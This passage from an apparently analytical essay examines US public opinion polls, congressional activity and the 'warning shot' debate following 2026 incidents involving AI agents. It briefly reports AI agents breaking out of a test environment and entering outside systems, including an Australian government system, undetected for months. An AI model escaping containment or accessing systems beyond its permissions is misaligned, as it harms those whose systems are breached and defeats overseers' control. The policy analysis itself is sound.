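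One reason for the small change may be that support for rules was already high. In a Fox News poll in late May, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The poll that Baeza Garcia described as showing overwhelming support for an AI agency came out on 20 July, the day before OpenAI's admission. Afterwards, MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters wanted new rules and thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough (Political Wire 2026, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*).

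When three-quarters of people already agree, an incident can do more to change how much they care than which side they take. There is some sign that people are starting to care more, as YouGov reported in September that concerns were rising quickly. But even after the break-ins, very few people named AI as the reason for their vote in November.

Republican voters had not fully followed Trump on AI, either. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. On AI, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, compared with 80% of Democrats. The poll took place a day or two after Trump's posts about a hoax, so many respondents may not have seen them. Still, the large unsure group suggests that these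 voters had not yet taken a cue from either Trump or his Republican critics.

People were more divided over slowing AI down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 55% said that slower development would be good, according to The Straits Times. In a Politico poll that month, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people were split over whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) notes that Trump's voters in particular wanted to stay ahead. After the incidents, China was still an argument against guardrails, even among people who took the danger seriously.

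It is also unclear which party gained. On 22 September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage on AI. A few days later, AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. The option to choose neither may explain much of the difference. The size of that group may help the coalition, because neither party can easily claim AI safety as its own while so many voters distrust both.

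### Break-ins or resignations?

The timing is a reason to doubt that the break-ins alone caused the burst of activity in Congress. OpenAI admitted its models' role on 21 July, but the bipartisan efforts multiplied only in September. Congress was away for much of August, which explains some of the delay. Cruz had also cancelled a pre-recess committee session on AI legislation because he wanted to focus on child safety, and he did not hold it before senators left, even after the news from Hugging Face.

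In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared AI could end humanity. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that new bipartisan efforts followed within about a week. LaCasse's headline, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributes Congress's focus on AI to cyberattacks, but the article cites people familiar with the Senate talks who said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated the bill.

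Hawley and Blumenthal cited the break-ins in a letter to congressional leaders, writing that the recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. But both senators had supported federal testing a year earlier, so the letter is better evidence of how they used the incidents than of a change in their views. A senator who had opposed testing until July and then endorsed it because of the Hugging Face incident would be stronger evidence that the incidents changed the politics.

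The break-ins may also have contributed to the resignations. An employee who already worried about losing control of AI could have decided to speak after agents got out of a test environment. The incidents would then have influenced Congress through people who understood them. Or the employees might have spoken anyway, because they could see newer and more capable models inside their companies. Interviews with them could help separate the two explanations, though people are not always reliable about what changed their minds.

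The election campaign makes the causes even harder to separate. Republicans faced anger about data centres in the same weeks, and Trump defended data centres on the day he signed the accord. He also had close ties to the industry. Greg Brockman and his wife, for example, gave a combined $25 million to a pro-Trump committee in 2025. A voluntary agreement was a natural compromise for a president who wanted to reassure voters without imposing costs on his allies. The Associated Press reported that some company leaders were themselves calling for a slowdown (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), and that probably made it easier for them to sign.

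Researchers could measure the effect on the public more precisely with Jones's daily survey of support for AI development. At 11 people a day, comparing the 60 days before 21 July with the 60 days after would give about 660 people in each period. If answers on his seven-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1.8, the margin of error on the change would be

1.96 × 1.8 × √(2 ÷ 660) ≈ 0.19 points.

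That would reveal a shift of 0.2 points. If a third of the respondents were Republicans, however, the margin of error for them alone would be about 0.34 points, so a smaller shift among them could go unnoticed. The comparison would work best over a few weeks, before the September warnings could affect the answers.

### Were these warning shots?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a warning shot, according to Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, even though the company had good reason to play the incident down. But the phrase also has some benefits for OpenAI, because it implies that nothing irreparable has happened yet and reminds investors and governments how powerful the company's models are.

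In the AI debate, "warning shot" often has a stricter meaning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, asked in 2020 what events might make many influential people, such as government officials and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk. By his definition, an event is a warning shot only if people heed it. As with Birkland's focusing events, nobody can be sure until afterwards whether an event qualifies. The definition also makes the claim that warning shots work automatically true. It is more useful to ask whether events like those of 2026 usually lead to protection.

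People who think near misses can be enough to change policy can point to Three Mile Island and, for Americans, thalidomide. Events after July partly support their view. Without anyone having died, Trump went from rejecting guardrails to signing an accord that included a promise about hacking, and senior Republicans discussed a power to block models. But a regulator with the power to act already existed before Three Mile Island, and a bill was already under way before the thalidomide scandal. The near misses of 2026 led to promises, and no regulator had the power to demand more.

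Others doubt that events persuade anyone who isn't already prepared to interpret them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, made a version of this argument in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). He noted that even after COVID-19, governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. The example has weakened somewhat, because Trump restricted federal funding for such research in May 2025. But that was five years after the pandemic began, and by then the debate over the virus's origin had become partisan.

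The events of September fit this view fairly well. Hawley and Blumenthal, who had already argued for testing, saw the break-ins as proof that they were right. Johnson, who wanted light regulation, still thought the companies could police themselves. Trump is the main exception, but even he moved only as far as a voluntary agreement. Voters are harder to place because most were already prepared to believe that AI was dangerous.

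In a related argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, wrote in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people need more than evidence of danger before they react. He drew on an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which they let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful because everyone who hears it knows that reacting is socially acceptable.

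On this account, politicians responded more to the employees' warnings than to the break-ins themselves. They could disregard a technical incident that their colleagues were not discussing, but several insiders speaking within days of each other made the subject respectable. That would explain why Congress was more active in September than in July. It would also mean that another break-in would probably not have the same effect unless people whom politicians trust spoke up about it. The explanation is attractive but hard to test, because the August recess would have produced a similar delay.

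Waiting for a warning shot is dangerous for a simpler reason, which is that a catastrophe might come first. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of an event that alarms people enough to produce strong rules, and a 2% chance of a catastrophe from which there is no recovery. If neither becomes more likely over time, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is about

2 ÷ (2 + 10) ≈ 17%.

The numbers are invented, but they show that the outcome depends on how common useful warnings are compared with catastrophes. If only one warning in five led to strong rules, the 10% would fall to 2%, and a useful warning would be as likely as a catastrophe to come first.

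The summer's incidents give some support to the view that smaller accidents will come before large ones. They also show that warnings can arrive late. If Cross's dates are right, the agents were active for about two months before the public heard of them, and Australia's government took about three months to learn that an agent had entered one of its systems. Waiting for warnings is a poor strategy if the people who receive them first have the most to lose from publishing them. A law requiring prompt incident reports would help, and Congress could pass one without a disaster.

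An alarming event could also make governments race to develop AI instead of restraining it. The Soviet satellite Sputnik harmed nobody in 1957, but it frightened Americans about Soviet technology, and within a year Congress had created NASA. An AI break-in could have a similar effect, because a military or an intelligence agency might want the same skills that make an agent dangerous in a test.

The evidence that the incidents sped up the AI race is mixed so far. Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, and Johnson warned of losing America's "edge". But both had argued for speed before July, so the incidents probably did not create that motive. Cross reports that OpenAI slowed its research after the break-in. In September, the United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China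 agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If the race did speed up, it may have done so in classified programmes or spending decisions, which the public record of these five months would not reveal.
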